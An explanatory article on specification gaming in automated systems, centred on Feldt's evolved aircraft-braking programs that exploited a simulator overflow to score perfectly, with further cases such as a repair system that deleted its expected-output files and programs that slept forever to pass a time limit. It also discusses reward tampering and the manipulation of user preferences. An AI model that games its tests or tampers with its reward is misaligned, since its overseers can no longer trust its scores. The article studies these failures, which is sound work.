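# Specification failures in automated systems: controllers that learn to avoid recorded errors

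## How a score can differ from what its designers want

A specification failure occurs when an automated system scores well on its designers' test but does not bring about what they wanted. Engineers often write a test rather than the system's rules, let a computer try a very large number of candidate programs, and keep the ones that score best. Researchers build many controllers (programs that choose actions from observations, usually called policies in machine learning) this way, and the method works well as long as higher scores correspond to results the designers want. In the best-known failure, software from the late 1990s braked landing aircraft in a simulator with such enormous force that, as the story goes, a calculation overflowed and the force was recorded as zero.

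The problem also occurs outside computing. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer for policymakers, compare it to the story of King Midas and to the economist's principal–agent problem, in which one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ. They also describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing trash to its handler. The handler presumably wanted a clean pool but rewarded each piece of trash, so the dolphin got more fish by storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces.

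### From a landing to a number

Take an invented example. An airfield wants a program that brakes aircraft after touchdown, and its engineers plan to find one by search. Six steps lie between the wish and the choice of a program:

1. The intended objective is what the designers want to happen, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here the aircraft should stop on the runway, undamaged, with everyone aboard unhurt.
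2. The specification is the written or coded statement of what counts as success. Say it has two criteria: stop within 300 metres, and never load the airframe with more than a set force.
3. A simulator, or a set of sensors on a real runway, produces values for distance and force.
4. A log stores some of those values.
5. Scoring code turns the log into one number.
6. An optimiser compares the numbers, keeps the candidates with good ones and makes new candidates from them.

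Steps 3 to 5 make up the evaluator, meaning everything that turns behaviour into a score. Distance and force are proxies: measurable quantities that stand in for the intended objective while the optimiser works on them. For one landing the scoring code might compute

penalty = max(0, *d* − 300) + *w* × max(0, *F* − *F*max)

where *d* is the stopping distance in the log, *F* the largest force in the log, *F*max the permitted force, and *w* a weight that converts excess force into metres. Each max(0, …) term is zero unless the aircraft exceeds the limit. The total over all test landings is the score, and zero is perfect.

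That formula does not include the true distance or the true force. Suppose program A stops every aircraft gently in 310 metres. Program B needs only 280, but it stops with a jolt that breaks the landing gear, and the jolt falls between two readings of the force. A receives a penalty of 10 per landing and B receives none, so the optimiser keeps B. A recorded error is a mistake that the evaluator registers, so the jolt is not one. The gap between readings is an evaluator fault, meaning a defect that makes the evaluator register something other than what happened.

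The specification can also lack a criterion. The formula doesn't include the centre line, for instance, so a program that swings the aircraft onto the grass within 300 metres gets a perfect score. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a real case in *Specification gaming*, a review from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the block raises that face, but the arm turned the block upside down, which also raises it and is much easier. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

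A score can also include a criterion but measure it wrongly, as with the jolt. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, people watched a simulated hand try to grasp an object, and their judgments trained a second model that supplied the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object. From the camera's angle, this looked much like holding the object, so people who knew what a grasp was mistook hovering for one.

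A score also leaves out situations that nobody tests. If every test landing takes place on a dry runway, a program that skids on ice gets the same score as one that does not. Rudner and Toner give the standard example from image recognition, where designers want a model that classifies any image correctly but specify the objective as making the fewest mistakes on a given set of labelled images. Images outside that set don't affect the score. Rudner and Toner consider problems that stay hidden in testing more worrying for anyone deciding whether to deploy a system, since engineers usually notice a robot that exploits a simulator bug long before it leaves the laboratory.

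Rudner and Toner use their own terms for parts of this chain. The ideal specification is the intended objective, such as moving a mug in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designers chose, which in this example requires the robot to keep a distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. The scheme is useful but has no separate category for the evaluator. A broken sensor and a badly trained controller would both appear as a gap between design and behaviour, although engineers would need to repair the sensor in one case and retrain the controller in the other.

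### What the optimiser has to go on

Evolutionary search is loosely modeled on natural selection. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002), a doctoral thesis that includes three papers on aircraft-braking software, describes the process. It starts with a population of imperfect candidate solutions. In genetic programming, the variant Feldt used, each candidate is a computer program. A fitness function scores every candidate, and high scorers have a better chance of entering the next generation, where the algorithm combines parts of them into new candidates and alters some parts at random. Before the run, a person has to choose the programs' building blocks, the population size, the mutation rate and the stopping condition, and specify which characteristics are good and which are bad. That specification is the main way the designers' purpose enters the process.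 If a program that brakes well and a program that breaks the landing gear between two readings get the same score, they have the same chance of entering the next generation.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one controller many times instead of breeding a population. The controller observes, acts and receives a reward, which is a number computed by a reward function. The training algorithm gradually changes the controller's parameters to increase the total reward over a whole sequence of actions. Reward that comes only at the end of a long task is hard to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. This can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall. Krakovna and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the designers added reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and going in circles to hit the same blocks then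 earned more reward than finishing the race. Shaping avoids this problem if it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the system gains reward for progress and loses the same amount for going back, so a full circle earns nothing.

Both procedures use only the score, even when the results are excellent. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The block and the move are both unexpected ways of scoring well. People admire Move 37 because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win at Go, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of novelty apart.

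They also argue that the danger grows with optimisation pressure, meaning how intensively a high score is sought, whether through more candidates, more training or a more capable system. A weak algorithm may never find the intricate behaviour that a slightly wrong specification rewards, so it may end up closer to what the designers meant than a strong one would. This is plausible, but they do not measure it in their review.

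### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependability (how far people can justifiably rely on a computer system) distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In Feldt's account, a fault is the ultimate cause of the trouble, such as a line of code that confuses feet with metres. When the program runs that line, the fault leads to an error, which is a wrong state in some part of the system. The braking program, for example, now holds a wrong value for the length of the runway. Many errors never reach the boundary of the system. A failure occurs only when an error does reach it and makes the system's service violate the specification, as when the aircraft rolls off the end of the runway.

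This "error" is narrower than the one in "recorded error", which keeps its everyday sense of a mistake in what the controller does.

Feldt adds that failure has no meaning without a specification, which leaves engineers vulnerable to faults in the specification itself. When the service and the specification disagree, either may be wrong, but a test can show the disagreement. In a specification failure the two agree, so a test of one against the other shows no fault. The Lego arm violated nothing that its designers had written, so under this definition it did not fail, and anyone who wants to say that it did must appeal to an intention that is not in the code. Safety engineers partly address this by adding a second specification of catastrophic failures that the system must avoid whatever else it does, but this covers only the catastrophes that somebody thought to list.

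The evaluator is also a computer system, so the terms fault, error and failure apply to it too. A fault in the simulator leads to an error, which is a wrong value in its memory. When that value reaches the log, the evaluator has failed to report what happened, even though the controller's score may be perfect.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Central bankers ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped estimate how much money the British public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called its results "troublesome and at times unhappy". Broad money grew far faster than the estimates predicted, and the relationship broke down within a couple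 of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thought a large part of the explanation was the new approach itself, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits.

Other countries had similar trouble. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a later recollection, Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed such relationships anyway. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect precisely the measures of money that central banks had picked as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he offered as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control. He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

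The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* links the sentence to her discussion of examination results. Her version is much broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure, and more absolute because it omits "will tend to". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observe that broader readings may have made the term ambiguous.

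Campbell's law comes from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate their programmes. It says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on that test, so the scores stopped measuring education and the teaching got worse. Goodhart's wording leaves out this second effect, the harm to the process being measured.

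Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. He cites a 1979 publication by Campbell, which came after the Sydney conference, so the claim that Campbell was first rests on earlier formulations, which go back to 1969.

Both laws describe people who know about the indicator and can gain from it. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target may also overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. The laws apply to automated systems only by analogy, because an evolutionary algorithm has no motives and no knowledge of indicators, but selection on the score is enough to produce a similar result. Neither law specifies how strongly a given proxy can be optimized before it fails, which is a question for formal work.

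### Problems that look similar

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking. Specification gaming is narrower than specification failure because it involves exploiting the gap between the specification and the intended outcome. An image classifier can score well on its test set and still misclassify photographs unlike any in that set, without exploiting this gap. The word "gaming" suggests intent, but random variation and selection are enough to produce the behaviour.

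An ordinary bug in a controller usually lowers its score. A program that confuses feet with metres, for example, overshoots in the simulator, its penalty rises, and the search discards it. But the search keeps a program that games the scoring rule, because gaming raises the score. The learning algorithm may be working very well when this happens, so Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the task specification.

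A simulator bug can let a system score well without doing what its designers want. One simulated robot, in training to walk, exploited such a bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" traces the failure to a deeper cause, an assumption about the simulated physics that the designers probably never noticed making. The article predicts similar failures outside simulators, for example in a traffic optimiser whose designers assumed that the routing infrastructure had no security holes.

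Reward tampering is interference with the reward signal. A braking program that gained write access to the log and filled it with zeros would be tampering. The overflow in the aircraft story would not count, because the scoring code ran exactly as written. Designers commonly assume that a system cannot affect its own specification, which may be true inside a sealed simulator. Outside one, the reward function is a computer file or a person's preference, and the system may be able to change either. Tampering is harder to identify when the reward depends on preferences. For example, a navigation service can satisfy its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear boundary between serving those preferences and manipulating them.

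A system can also learn the wrong goal under a correct score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the braking specification is complete, the evaluator has no faults, and every test runway happens to have a red light at the 300-metre mark. A controller may learn to stop before the light instead of within the required distance. Both rules produce the same actions and the same perfect score in every test, so no formula applied to those tests can distinguish them. On a runway with the light at 500 metres, the controller brakes smoothly and stops far too late. A working evaluator would record that error, but it would still give full marks to the upturned Lego block. Some researchers would still count this as a specification fault. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. Either way, the airfield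 can fix the problem by adding runways with the light in other places, without changing the penalty formula.

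## The aircraft-braking program that scored perfectly

The braking software in the story came out of research on dependable computers. To avoid relying on one program, engineers sometimes have separate teams write several to the same specification, run them side by side and let them vote on the output. This method, called N-version programming, hides a mistake unless most of the versions make it on the same input. By the 1990s it had two known weaknesses. Each extra version cost nearly as much as the first, and programmers with similar training tended to go wrong on the same inputs. Feldt (1998) proposed a cheaper source of versions in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*. A computer could evolve dozens of them without supervision, and changing the settings between runs would force them to differ.

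Robert Feldt was then at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, where his department already had a simulator of an aircraft arresting system. Such a system catches an aircraft on the runway and brings it to a stop.

### The cable, the drums and the limits

The arriving aircraft attaches to a cable, and the cable pulls tape off two drums as the aircraft rolls on. A computer sets the pressure of the brakes on the drums, and Feldt evolved programs for that computer. Once for every 10 m of cable, each program took in the length of cable already out and the drum's rotation speed, and returned a brake pressure for the next 10 m. The inputs did not include the aircraft's mass, which ranged from 4,000 to 25,000 kg. Arrival speeds ranged from 30 to 100 m/s.

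Most of the requirements come from a US Air Force specification for a portable arresting system. Feldt added the ranges of mass and speed and set the critical length of the tape at 335 m. Within the limits, a program should stop each aircraft as close as possible to a target distance. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) gives this distance as 275 m.

Take an aircraft of 20,000 kg that arrives at 80 m/s. Its kinetic energy is

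½ × 20,000 × 80² = 6.4 × 10⁷ J,

a little under three quarters of the most the system has to handle (8.81 × 10⁷ J). A constant force removes energy equal to force times distance, so an even stop in 300 m needs 6.4 × 10⁷ / 300, or about 213,000 N (213 kN). Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of 10.7 m/s², which is 1.1 g, and the stop lasts 7.5 seconds. The simulator advances in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, so it computes this landing in 120 steps. In the first of them the aircraft covers 5 m.

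| Criterion | Limit | Even stop in 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun | Stop before 335 m | 300 m |
| Cable | At most 360 kN in the cable or tape | The two sides of the cable share the 213 kN |
| Retardation | At most 2.8 g on the pilot | 1.1 g |
| Hook force | The aircraft's structural limit, which varies with mass and speed | 213 kN |

This landing is comfortable, but the range of aircraft makes the task hard. The same 213 kN would slow a 4,000 kg aircraft at 5.4 g, almost twice the pilot's limit. A good program therefore has to brake light and heavy aircraft differently, using only the motion of the drum to tell them apart. It has to do this quickly, because a heavy aircraft that meets too little resistance at the start will run out of tape.

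### How a landing became a penalty

For each simulated landing, the scoring code took four values: the stopping distance, the largest force in the cable, the largest force on the hook and the largest deceleration. It turned each value into a penalty and added up the penalties from 25 landings with different masses and speeds. A perfect program would score zero.

*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, a 1999 workshop paper by Feldt, describes the penalty for overrun. An aircraft that passed 335 m incurred 80% of the maximum penalty, which was normally 1,000, plus up to another 20% depending on its speed at that point. A program that almost stopped the aircraft therefore scored better than one that hardly braked. Half of the settings also included a small linear penalty for aircraft that did stop. It fell from 30 at the start of the run to zero at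 the target distance, then rose to 30 again at 335 m.

With the target at 275 m, the worked landing incurs a linear penalty of

30 × (300 − 275) / (335 − 275) = 12.5.

Without linear penalties, a landing inside the limits receives no penalty, even if the aircraft stops in 150 m at 2.2 g, provided the hook can take the load. Feldt points out that the score then measures only the amount of failure, so any two landings inside the limits count as equally good.

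A perfect score is more suspicious with linear penalties on than with them off. With them off, any program that keeps all 25 landings inside the limits legitimately scores zero. With them on, every aircraft would also have to stop exactly at the target. Feldt writes that the other criteria had similar penalties, and if those rose steadily from zero force, a perfect program would have to stop the aircraft without pulling on it. No real landing could do that, so a score of exactly zero with linear penalties on would point to a fault in the evaluator.

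### A suspiciously good first result

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, tells the overflow story in two paragraphs. Feldt is a co-author, so the account is first-hand, written about two decades after the events.

The episode reportedly dates to 1997. Feldt thought the problem was difficult and expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once. They seemed to brake even heavy bombers very efficiently. Such quick success was suspicious. Checks of the evolutionary algorithm found no bugs, so the physics simulator became the next suspect.

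The simulator miscalculated the force when the aircraft's hook attached to the cable. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs applied a force so large that the number did not fit in memory and rolled over, and the simulator sometimes estimated the force as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft, hook or cable and no deceleration for the pilot, so the programs got perfect scores for landings that would have torn a real aircraft apart.

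By this account, the score included the forces on the pilot and the airframe, so the problem was a faulty evaluator, not a missing criterion.

### Zero force does not stop an aircraft

The story as Lehman and colleagues tell it has a problem. If the force on the aircraft really had been zero, it would have passed the 335 m mark still moving at 80 m/s. Under the published rules, the penalty for that is at least 800 per landing, or at least 20,000 over 25 such landings. A program with no braking force would have been among the worst in the population on overrun, however gentle it was on the pilot.

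An earlier scoring rule with no penalty for overrun might explain this, but not well. The published penalties date from 1998 and 1999, and the rule in use in 1997 may have differed. Without an overrun penalty, zero force would have scored perfectly, but so would a program that always returned zero pressure. Random variation produces that program far more easily than one that overflows a calculation, so the search would not have needed the overflow. It would also be odd to describe the result as efficient braking.

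More likely, the recorded force differed from the force that moved the simulated aircraft. The aircraft stopped, or at least the evaluator registered a stop, while the values used for scoring came out harmless. Lehman and colleagues attribute the fault to the force calculation at the hook, which fits this explanation if the simulator computed that force separately from the aircraft's motion.

### How an enormous force could pass as a small one

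Lehman and colleagues print no code, so the mechanisms below are inferred from how computers store numbers. They apply only if the simulator did not cap the brake pressure. The evolved programs could return huge values because they could multiply and divide freely. Half of the published settings also gave them the exponential function, whose result exceeds the range of a standard 64-bit floating-point number once its input passes about 710.

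**Integer wrap-around.** The simulator may have moved the aircraft with the true force but kept a copy for scoring as a 32-bit integer, which usually holds values up to 2,147,483,647. In wrap-around arithmetic, a result that is too large loses a multiple of 2³², or 4,294,967,296. A force of 3 billion newtons becomes −1,294,967,296, which is below the cable's limit of 360,000 N, so a test for forces above the limit adds no penalty. A force of 6 billion newtons becomes 1,705,032,704 and gets the full penalty. Only exact multiples of 2³² become zero, but slightly more than half of all overflowing values come out negative or small enough to pass. This agrees with the remark that the force was only sometimes zero. Integer overflow is also a familiar fault in working control software, including that of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

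The simulated aircraft would stop almost immediately. Stopping 20,000 kg from 80 m/s within one 62.5 ms step takes 25.6 million newtons, 71 times the cable's limit, and a deceleration of 130 g. A force of billions of newtons would make the computed speed negative. If the simulator ended a landing once the speed was zero or less, it would record a stop about 5 m from the start. That stop incurs no penalty with linear penalties off, and about 29.5 with them on, out of a possible total of roughly 4,000 for the landing. Even the higher figure would look nearly perfect compared with the scores of ordinary programs.

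Feldt's published experiments used a simulator that he had translated from C into Java, and Lehman and colleagues do not specify which version had the fault. In Java, whole-number arithmetic wraps around when the result is too large, but converting a floating-point number that is too large gives the largest whole number available, which the scoring code would have penalised. Wrap-around could therefore have occurred in the Java version only if the simulator computed the force in whole numbers from the start.

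The anecdote's heading refers to floating-point overflow, in which a result that is too large becomes a special value, infinity, rather than wrapping around. Infinity is greater than 360,000, so an ordinary limit test catches it and the program gets the full penalty.

Further arithmetic can turn infinity into "not a number", or NaN, which is harder to notice. The computer stores this value when infinity is subtracted from infinity or multiplied by zero, because neither result is defined. Any test of whether NaN is greater than another value comes out false, so code that adds a penalty when the force is greater than the limit adds none. Programmers often find the largest force in a landing by starting at zero and replacing that value whenever a greater one appears. NaN never counts as greater, so the recorded maximum stays at zero.

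NaN also spreads through a calculation, from the force to the deceleration, then to the speed and the position. A simulator that continues while the speed is greater than zero would end the landing, and a test of whether the position is greater than 335 m would find no overrun. All four criteria would show no violation, even though the aircraft no longer had a valid speed or position. The recorded values would not need to differ from the simulated motion, because both would be invalid. With linear penalties on, the total might also become NaN, and the outcome would depend on how the selection code ranked such a score.

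NaN requires fewer assumptions than wrap-around, since one bad value gets past every test, and it fits the heading. Wrap-around better matches the description of numbers that roll over to zero. A mixture is also possible, since Java converts NaN to the integer zero. Which repair would have worked depends on which error occurred. Scoring code that accepts a landing only when the force is at or below the limit will reject NaN, but it will still accept a wrapped force of minus 1.3 billion newtons.

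### The runs that Feldt published

Feldt's published results differ sharply from the quick success of 1997. For the 1998 article, Feldt ran the system five times at each of 16 settings. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for 200 generations. Together, the runs simulated about 400 million landings and took five days without human help. He then tested the best program from each of the 80 runs on 10,000 landings, using 100 speeds for each of 100 masses.

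On average, the programs stayed within every limit in 87.01% of the landings. The best program failed on 392 landings and the worst on 3,609. Feldt concludes in his doctoral thesis that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

These failure rates suggest that programs could no longer exploit the overflow. The 10,000 test landings ran in the same kind of simulation as the landings used for selection, and the same four values decided whether each one passed. If programs could still have hidden a huge force, the test would have counted those landings as successes too, and the success rate would have been close to 100%. Because the test used the same criteria as selection, the best program's 96.08% is the share of landings in which the evaluator registered no violation. A separate simulator or a real runway might have given a different figure.

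The failures look like what a hard control problem would produce. With light, fast aircraft, the programs mostly exceeded the 2.8 g limit, often only slightly, and Feldt suspects that they did not account properly for mass. With the heaviest and fastest aircraft, they exceeded the hook limit or ran out of tape. A third group of failures came from the Air Force specification, which gives the hook limit only for certain combinations of mass and speed. These failures clustered just below those points. Feldt suggests asking the client whether a limit that varies smoothly with mass and speed would be closer to what they want.

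None of the 400 programs in one set, each tested on the same 10,000 landings, exceeded the cable limit of 360 kN. Feldt infers that the cable may be stronger than necessary and that the client might save money with a weaker one. After the overflow, an engineer would first want to check the force measurement, because a fault there could also explain the lack of violations. Rough arithmetic supports Feldt's reading. Even at the full 2.8 g, a 25,000 kg aircraft needs a pull of 687 kN, and once enough tape is out for the two sides of the cable to run almost parallel, each carries about 343 kN. But a decision to buy a weaker cable would rest on forces computed by Feldt's simplified simulator, which leaves out oscillations from the stretch of the tape. These could produce higher peaks in a real cable.

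Voting between versions, Feldt's original purpose, had limited success. The largest improvement from combining three of the ten best programs cut failures from 559 to 444. The best programs tended to fail on the same landings. Feldt used another 435 programs to test a theorem that versions built with more dissimilar methods fail together less often. This was true on average, but the theorem's strict ordering did not hold.

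An evaluator fault would have been worse for this plan than for an ordinary search. The same simulator scores every version, so all of them can learn the same exploit. If three programs each demand an enormous force, a vote between them produces an enormous force. In the 1998 article Feldt calls it "crucial that the evaluation environment is free from errors" and describes the environment as a single point of failure. His reason is that all the versions depend on it, just as all the teams in N-version programming depend on one specification. That reason is general, so the passage may not refer to the overflow.

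### How the story changed

Feldt mentions no overflow in the 1998 article, the 1999 workshop paper or the study of 435 programs. For a fuller description of the experiment, he refers readers to a technical report, *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Generate Multiple Software Variants* (Feldt, 1998). Its abstract covers the 80 programs and their tests but contains no mention of a simulator fault. The other long account from that year is his licentiate thesis, *Using genetic programming to systematically force software diversity* (Feldt, 1998). It would have been natural to leave a failed early trial out of a short article about something else. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually fix such bugs and move on.

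The 1997 date is plausible. The journal received Feldt's article in July 1998, with all 80 runs complete. *Generating Multiple Diverse Software Versions with Genetic Programming* (Feldt, 1998), a conference paper from that August, outlined the experimental environment. Trouble with the simulator in 1997 would fit the period when he was building the system, but the year comes from the later account.

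Other details had changed by 2018. Lehman and colleagues place the landing on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's papers from the time describe a runway, and the requirements come from an Air Force specification for portable equipment. The heavy bombers are also hard to reconcile with the published experiments, in which the heaviest aircraft was 25,000 kg. A modern heavy bomber weighs about three times that when empty. Perhaps the simulator had a wider range in 1997, or perhaps "heavy bomber" was a loose name for the heaviest aircraft it simulated.

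The heading "Floating Point Overflow Lands an Airplane" could make readers think that software flew the aircraft down. Feldt's programs only set the pressure on two brake drums after the aircraft had caught the cable. They did not control its engines, flaps or steering, so a retelling that calls the program an autopilot describes a different machine with far more ways to go wrong.

None of these changes affects the central claim, which rests on a participant's memory and agrees with the published design in several respects. The project did use a simulator, a sum of penalties with zero as perfect, and programs that could return very large numbers. The account is good evidence that an evolutionary search can find a fault in an evaluator that its designers don't know about. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and chose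 from 90 submissions, so projects in which the search found no fault in the simulator had no reason to be included. It also doesn't support the idea that such faults emerge only under heavy optimisation pressure, since this one appeared almost at once.

### From exploit to test method

Lehman and colleagues write that the braking experiment led to ideas about using evolutionary search to test software and to refine engineers' knowledge of requirements. They add that later researchers identified this work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies optimisation to problems such as testing.

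In the 1999 paper, Feldt uses the evolved programs to find out which landings are difficult and which requirements conflict before anyone designs the real controller. For example, some programs did better on deceleration but worse on overrun, while others did the reverse. An engineer could then ask the client which limit matters more. Feldt cautions that the difficulties may come from genetic programming rather than the braking problem, since his programs had no memory of their own in which to compare one checkpoint with another.

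His doctoral thesis extends the idea with a prototype called WiseR. A developer writes a program, and an evolutionary search builds tests for it from small pieces of code, favouring tests that reveal behaviour the developer has not yet seen. The developer reviews each unexpected result and decides whether to change the program, change the specification or accept the result as correct. In a small case study, Feldt found that the tests exposed problems in both the program and its specification.

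## Other simulators and tests that were exploited

The overflow in the braking simulator is one of 32 anecdotes in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Many other famous cases come from that collection or from a public list that draws on it, and the way people gathered them limits the conclusions they support.

### Where the stories come from

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs, robots and artificial organisms in computers. They picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection from the 90 submissions and made everyone behind a chosen story a co-author, so most of the accounts are first-hand. They also call the accounts fact-checked, but describe no check by anyone outside the projects.

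The article arranges its 32 anecdotes under 27 headings. Only 11 of these headings concern badly specified scores or bugs that a search exploited. The rest cover valid solutions that nobody expected and behaviour that resembles biology.

Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the DeepMind review, has compiled the public list since April 2018 by merging earlier lists and taking submissions through an online form. She looks for behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than a poor solution. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of her spreadsheet saved in April 2024, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Her post still invited submissions in March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, so the live list may be longer.

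The cases in the saved copy go back to 1983. They include a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on the back. Some entries cite journal articles, but the source for the vacuum cleaner is a tweet, and the source for another case is a comment in an online forum. Fourteen of the 62 entries credit Lehman and colleagues, so adding the two collections together would count those cases twice.

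### Criteria that left something out

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the simple neural networks that drove their joints. Lehman and colleagues describe his first attempts to make the creatures move over land. Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, and hoped that limbs or snake-like motion would evolve. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

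Taller bodies scored higher because their centres moved farther when they fell. If a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples without sliding, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 m/s over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, and neither needs a working joint. The search could therefore improve the score by adding height alone, whereas a leg is useless until several parts work together.

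Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation, so that any fall from its initial height happened before scoring began. This seems to have worked in his simulator, where creatures went on to evolve real locomotion, but other simulators could still be exploited in a similar way. An entry from 2018 in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a learning system that could alter its own body and developed extremely long legs, which let it reach the goal by falling forward.

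Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with different software, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A tower's lowest block stays on the ground, so towers now earned nothing.

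Some creatures in the next experiments were again very tall and scored almost ten times better, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting without really jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air. The scores alone would have made the repair look like a great success.

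Both scores followed one point on the body, when a jump requires the whole body to leave the ground. A better score would find the lowest block afresh at each moment:

score = max over *t* of (min over *i* of *h*ᵢ(*t*))

where *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the height of block *i* at time *t*. A tower gets zero. A somersaulting pole gets very little, because its head is near the ground while its foot is in the air. Lehman and colleagues do not report whether Krcah tried anything like this, or how he dealt with the somersaults.

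A missing criterion can be very simple. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was given a sorting program to fix. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, but not that they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another project, an evolved lens system met every formal requirement and beat two published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had specified a limit on thickness, probably because any optical engineer would have rejected such a lens on sight.

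### Physics that gave away energy

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells and scored them on how well they moved. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by the number of cells in the robot. It treated large robots as less stable and simulated them in finer steps than small ones.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots shrank to only a few cells, which gave them a large time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. When it did, it pushed the cells back out, adding energy that the robots had not supplied. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

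Many simulators treat the ground as a stiff spring that pushes back harder the deeper an object sinks. If this one did, a cell falling at speed *v* could sink by up to *v* × Δ*t* before the simulator registered the collision, where Δ*t* is the time step. The energy in a spring grows with the square of its compression, so doubling the time step could quadruple the energy this error adds.

Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and adjusted the time step calculation so that cells sank less. Later robots from the same system moved like inchworms or galloped a little like horses. These changes evidently made other gaits competitive, though reducing the sinking may not have eliminated all the free energy.

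Sims's swimming creatures gained energy from numerical errors in his simulator. It first used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant throughout each step. For a part that vibrates like a weight on a spring, the simplest version of the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔ*t*)² at every step, where ω is the rate of vibration in radians per second. When ωΔ*t* is 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and doubles in 70 steps. Slow movements gain little energy this way, but creatures that twitched small body parts very fast moved through the water at impossible speeds. Sims fixed this bug and a collision bug that threw creatures into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together. After the fixes, the creatures found ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics.

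Patching did not always work. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this and ran the search again, but the new results broke another physical law. They then gave up on the collaboration. Their model was presumably reliable for the arrangements that physicists normally study, but the search found arrangements on which nobody had tested the model.

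### Records that programs could change or predict

In a second well-known GenProg failure, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though all of them were still visibly broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing.

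After the deletion, every other program in the population got full marks too, so the program responsible gained no lasting advantage, and the search could no longer select good programs over bad ones. This case is the closest one here to reward tampering, because the program altered something that the evaluator relied on.

Lehman and colleagues group this case with the empty list and a third case, in which programs stayed within a limit on processor time by sleeping forever. They report that a new fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour "eventually" resolved all three and produced properly repaired programs, but they do not say how many attempts it took.

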